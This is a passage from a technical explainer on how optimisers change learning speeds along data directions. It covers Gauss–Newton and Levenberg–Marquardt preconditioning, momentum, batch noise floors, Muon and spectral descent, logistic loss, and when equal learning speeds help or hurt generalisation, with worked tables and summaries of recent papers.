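
When μ = 0, the method is Gauss–Newton and the factor is 1 − η for every direction with a nonzero singular value. When μ is much larger than σ_max², the factor is close to 1 − (η/μ)σ_i², so the method behaves like plain gradient descent with step size η/μ.

The table shows this for the two directions with σ = 6 and σ = 1. The preconditioned runs use η = 1. The last two columns give the number of steps needed to reduce the loss to 1%.

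| Method | Error removed per step, σ = 6 | Error removed per step, σ = 1 | Steps, energy 0.9 / 0.1 | Steps, energy 0.5 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| μ = 1 | 97% | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| μ = 4 | 90% | 20% | 6 | 9 |
| μ = 36 | 50% | 2.7% | 43 | 72 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.02 | 72% | 2% | 57 | 97 |

If μ equals the smallest σ_i², the fastest direction learns less than twice as fast as the slowest. If μ is larger, directions with σ_i² far below μ remain slow. With η = 1, the first step from zero weights gives the ridge regression solution with penalty μ, and later steps gradually remove the effect of the penalty.

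The number of steps understates the computation required, because each preconditioned step has to solve a system of linear equations. With μ = 0 and η = 1, that system is the original least-squares problem. Iterative solvers avoid inverting M directly but, like gradient descent, they slow down when M's eigenvalues are widely spread.

### Preconditioning in neural networks

*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rates for networks in the fixed-feature regime, with NTK eigenvalues in place of σ_i². Its Gauss–Newton method drops eigenvalues below a cutoff to avoid numerical errors, so the network never learns the corresponding directions.

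The first experiment used a small network trained on a sum of three sine waves, sampled at 100 points. With Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies shrank at nearly the same exponential rate. Levenberg–Marquardt gave results between those of Gauss–Newton and gradient descent, depending on the damping parameter μ. The advantage over gradient descent ended once the network's features began to change substantially.

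In a second test, networks learned solutions of the Poisson equation at three frequencies. Gradient descent and the optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, reduced the loss quickly at first. Levenberg–Marquardt started more slowly, but it reduced the loss at a similar rate at all three frequencies, and its advantage over Adam grew with frequency.

The paper also tests whether preconditioning makes a network reach feature learning sooner. If grokking occurs because a network spends a long time fitting the data with its initial features, faster fitting should shorten the delay. Preconditioning shortened it for modular addition and for the polynomial task of Kumar and colleagues. In the polynomial task, the delay also no longer grew with the output scale, but Jiang, Voronin and colleagues reduced μ as they increased the scale, which may account for part of this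 result.

On 1,000 MNIST images with enlarged initial weights, Levenberg–Marquardt shortened the delay but ended with lower test accuracy than first-order methods. Switching to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, after 2,000 iterations removed the difference. A transformer trained on modular addition with a generalised Gauss–Newton method reached only about 45% validation accuracy, compared with nearly 100% for Adam. Switching it to Adam eventually gave full accuracy, but only after about as many further iterations as training with Adam from the start.

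These results are good evidence that preconditioning equalises learning speeds while the features are nearly fixed. The evidence that it makes feature learning start earlier is mixed. In the transformer, the early preconditioned steps saved no time, so fitting the data quickly with the initial features didn't prepare the network to learn better ones.

Abreu, Kakade and Vyas (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, applied full Gauss–Newton preconditioning to language models with up to 150 million weights. This method needed 5.4 times fewer iterations than strong existing optimisers, and a version that treated each layer separately did almost as well. The experiment estimates how many iterations better curvature information could save, but not how much computing time.

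### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous weight change to each new step. The error e_t along u_i then follows

e_{t+1} = (1 + β − ησ_i²)e_t − βe_{t−1}

Substituting e_t = r^t gives a quadratic equation for r, and the root with the larger absolute value sets the long-run rate. For very weak directions, this root is about 1 − ησ_i²/(1 − β), as if the step size were multiplied by 1/(1 − β), which is 2 for β = 0.5 and 10 for β = 0.9. Once ησ_i² exceeds (1 − √β)², both roots have absolute value √β, and the error oscillates as it shrinks.

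With momentum β = 0.5 and η = 0.02, the loss along the weak direction in our example falls by about 8% per step instead of 4%. The loss along the strong direction falls by about 50% per step on average, which is slower than the 92% without momentum but still much faster than along the weak direction. The total loss reaches 1% after 29 steps for the better-aligned labels and 47 for the others, compared with 57 and 97 without momentum. Momentum therefore shortens the slow phase, but the strong direction is still learned first.

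With the best settings, the strongest and weakest directions converge at the same long-run rate. The number of steps needed is then proportional to σ_max/σ_min, rather than to its square as in plain gradient descent. In the example, the loss reaches 1% after 17 steps for the better-aligned labels and 16 for the others, compared with 42 for plain gradient descent with its best step size. However, the strong direction overshoots, so the loss for the better-aligned labels first rises to almost five times its initial value.

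When the spectrum follows a power law, a fixed momentum coefficient β acts like a larger step size, so it changes the constant in the learning curve but not the exponent. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves that momentum can improve the exponent in a linear model on random features if its settings change with the size of the model and the amount of data.

### The floor left by small batches

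Most large models train on small random batches of examples. For the squared loss, the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, so the average error along each direction still follows the convergence formula. But the gradient varies from batch to batch, and this variation can keep the weights moving after the average error has vanished.

Suppose that no weights can fit an amount R of the label energy, and that the leftover residuals have similar sizes on all examples. Near the best solution, a random batch of B examples adds a variance of about η²σ_i⁴R/B to the error along u_i at each step. The update also multiplies the existing variance by (1 − ησ_i²)². The two effects balance when the variance is

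(R/B) · ησ_i²/(2 − ησ_i²)

With R = 0.1, B = 10 and η = 0.02, the noise floor is 0.0056 for σ = 6 and 0.0001 for σ = 1. The directions that gradient descent learns first therefore have the highest noise floor. With the 0.9/0.1 labels, the floor exceeds the remaining slow-phase error after about 70 steps. A smaller step size lowers the floor but lengthens the slow phase, while a larger batch lowers the floor without changing the speed of learning.

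If the model can fit every label exactly, R is zero and the noise falls to zero as the loss does. Otherwise, Gauss–Newton preconditioning gives every direction the same noise floor, (R/B) · η/(2 − η), whereas without it the weak directions have a lower floor than the strong ones.

### Muon equalises a gradient's singular values

Muon is an optimiser for the weight matrices of neural networks, and developers have used it to train language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe its update. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix, combined with momentum from earlier steps, and let G = PSQᵀ be its singular value decomposition. Muon replaces S with the identity matrix, so the step is

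W_{t+1} = W_t − ηPQᵀ

Every nonzero singular value of the update is then 1.

These are singular vectors of the gradient matrix G, not of the data. A column of P has one entry per output of the layer and a column of Q has one per input, while u_i has one per training example. The difference matters even in a linear model with one output. The weight matrix is then a single row, so G has only one singular value, and Muon without momentum just rescales the gradient to length one. With small steps, the weights follow the same path as under gradient descent, and the model still learns strong data directions first.

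In practice, Muon approximates PQᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that AdamW still trains the embeddings, the one-dimensional parameters and the output layer. Muon therefore doesn't train the output layer, the part of a language model most like a linear model on fixed features.

With several outputs, the gradient's singular vectors can match the principal directions of the inputs. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where they do, a linear classifier whose classes have perpendicular means and different frequencies. It compares gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealised Muon without momentum. Gradient descent learns frequent classes faster, while under spectral gradient descent the weight for every class grows by η per step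 until it reaches its final value.

In one of the paper's examples, the classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, the means have length 1, and the variance within classes is 0.125. With η = 0.01, gradient descent completes 95% of the learning for these classes after about 480, 700 and 920 steps, respectively. Spectral descent completes all of it after about 80, 71 and 62 steps. The rarest class finishes first under spectral descent because its final weight is the smallest.

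In experiments, the full Muon optimiser showed a clearer advantage over gradient descent than over Adam. On three datasets with misleading cues, Muon had higher accuracy on the worst-performing group than stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which trains on small batches). Adam eventually matched Muon on two of them and did better on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. When trained on short stories, Muon learned both frequent and rare words faster than Adam.

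Adam doesn't equalise the singular values of its updates. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) analysed a single step on imbalanced data and found that the smallest singular value of Adam's update can be less than a quarter of the largest, while those of Muon's update are nearly equal.

### A strong direction with no information

*Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on phase retrieval. The inputs have variance 1 + λ along a "spike" direction perpendicular to the signal w* and variance 1 along all others. The spike therefore has high variance but is uninformative, like the widest axis of Chou and colleagues' elongated clouds.

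The network adds up the squared outputs of many hidden units. From a small, symmetric start, three numbers describe it completely: its strength a along the signal, b along the spike and c along each remaining direction. While they are all small, gradient flow gives approximately

da/dt = 24a, db/dt = 8(1 + λ)b and dc/dt = 8c

With λ = 10, the spike's strength grows a hundredfold while the signal's grows only 3.5-fold. Under spectral descent, the square roots of a, b and c grow at the same speed for any λ. The spike stops growing when its contribution to the predictions is too large, and the signal then becomes dominant.

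Braun, Bao and colleagues proved that the first stage lasts a constant number of steps under spectral descent, whatever the input dimension d. Their bound for gradient descent grows as log d. With the largest step sizes the theorems allow, the second-stage bounds are of order √(d + λ) for spectral descent and λ log d for gradient descent, where λ is the strength of the spike. The second-stage bound is therefore smaller for spectral descent only if the spike is strong enough.

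In simulations with 300 dimensions, spectral descent found the signal when both the spike and the step size were large, but gradient descent did not. Spectral descent also made progress when the input variances followed a power law and the signal lay along weak directions. The loss remained erratic for both methods in that test, so the results are evidence more of what the networks learned than of how quickly they reduced the loss.

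Small batches add gradient noise, which can undo some of this equalising. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies a two-layer linear network in which each mode has strength θ and target s. Without noise, spectral descent uses only the sign of the gap s − θ, so a gap of 0.3 produces the same push as a gap of 0.1. If we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 to the gap before taking the sign, the average pushes become 0.24 and 0.08. These are again nearly proportional to the gaps, so stronger modes learn sooner.

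In low-rank reconstruction experiments, the model learned modes in parallel with full batches and one after another with small batches. Smaller batches also gave representations of lower effective rank in vision and language models. The theory predicts less separation between modes than the experiments showed, and Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that their simplified noise model may be the reason.

### Logistic loss

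For labels of +1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example with prediction f and label y is log(1 + exp(−yf)). Its derivative with respect to f is −py, where p = 1/(1 + exp(yf)) is the probability the model gives the wrong class. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes the vector of predictions by ηK(p ∘ y), where p ∘ y multiplies each label by its own p.

At zero weights, every p is 1/2, so the first update is half that of the squared loss and is largest in the same directions. Afterwards, p falls fastest on the examples that the model classifies confidently. The curvature on each example is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 1/2 and 0.045 when yf = 3. Because the curvature differs between examples, the u_i no longer evolve independently, and their rates change with the predictions.

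The effect of σ is still clear if all the label energy lies on a single direction. Every example then has the same value of m = yf. With small steps, m grows by ησ²/(1 + e^m) per step, so the loss depends on the number of steps t only through ησ²t. Training therefore reaches any given loss 36 times as fast when the labels lie on a direction with σ = 6 as when they lie on one with σ = 1. With η = 0.02, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.054 in about 28 steps for the strong direction and 1,000 for the weak one.

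Even the strong direction eventually slows down, because the gradient shrinks as the predictions improve. Late in training, the average loss is close to 1/(ησ²t), so halving it requires doubling the total number of steps. With the squared loss, the remaining loss along the same direction would fall by 92% at every step. Newton's method also removes this slow phase. It divides the gradient by the current curvature, so m increases by 1 + e^(−m) per step and the loss eventually falls by a factor of about e per step.

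Alignment still seems to help when the directions interact, since Imani and colleagues found the same ranking of image features under squared and logistic loss. Their comparison doesn't test whether the squared-loss formula predicts training times under logistic loss.

### What equal speeds cost

Equal speeds also make a model fit noise on weak directions sooner. To see when this matters, suppose the directions with σ = 6 and σ = 1 each have one unit of noise energy, and new examples vary in the same way as the training examples. The table gives the lowest test error each method can reach by stopping early. Errors are in the same units as the noise, and gradient descent uses η = 0.02.

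| Signal energy, strong / weak direction | Gradient descent | Equal speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0.1 | 1.00 after 2 steps | 1.67 |
| 10 / 10 | 1.91 after 119 steps | 1.82 |
| 0.1 / 10 | 1.91 after 119 steps | 1.67 |

Gradient descent works better than an optimiser that fits both directions at the same speed when the signal is on the strong direction, because it can stop before fitting the noise on the weak one. If the weak direction carries a lot of signal, gradient descent fits all the noise on the strong direction by the time it has learned that signal. The equal-speed optimiser then reaches a lower error in far fewer steps.

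The choice of optimiser can also affect which solution training reaches. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) compares gradient descent with natural gradient descent in linear models with more features than examples. For the squared loss, natural gradient descent builds its preconditioner from the matrix of average products between features. Starting from zero weights, the two methods reach the same solution if these averages are taken over only the training examples, but different solutions if they are taken over the whole distribution of inputs.

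Natural gradient descent that uses the whole distribution converges to the weights with the smallest average squared prediction on new examples, among all weights that fit the training labels exactly. If the labels are pure noise, every nonzero prediction is an error, so no other exact fit generalises better. Amari and colleagues found that natural gradient descent can generalise better than gradient descent when labels are noisy, when the model can't express the target, or when the signal is poorly aligned with the features. Gradient descent generalises better when labels are clean and well aligned. Damping gives solutions between the two, which can generalise better than either.

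A similar dependence on the task appears when the features are learned. *How Does Preconditioning Guide* (2025) found that learned features reflect the directions the preconditioner favours, and that generalisation improves when the target also aligns with those directions.

Equal learning speeds can also prevent a network from finding structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but showed it only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. With SGD, the network learned a shared rank-4 representation that also worked for the unseen pairs. With spectral descent, it fitted the training pairs just as well but memorised them separately. The spectral descent training also used small batches, so batch noise doesn't always restore the benefits of learning strong patterns first.

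Their experiment with a misleading cue shows that neither SGD nor Muon is always better. They added a pixel to each MNIST training image whose position indicated the digit, then tested the networks on images without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached the higher peak accuracy because it learned the digit's shape first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, a case in which SGD learned the pixel first.
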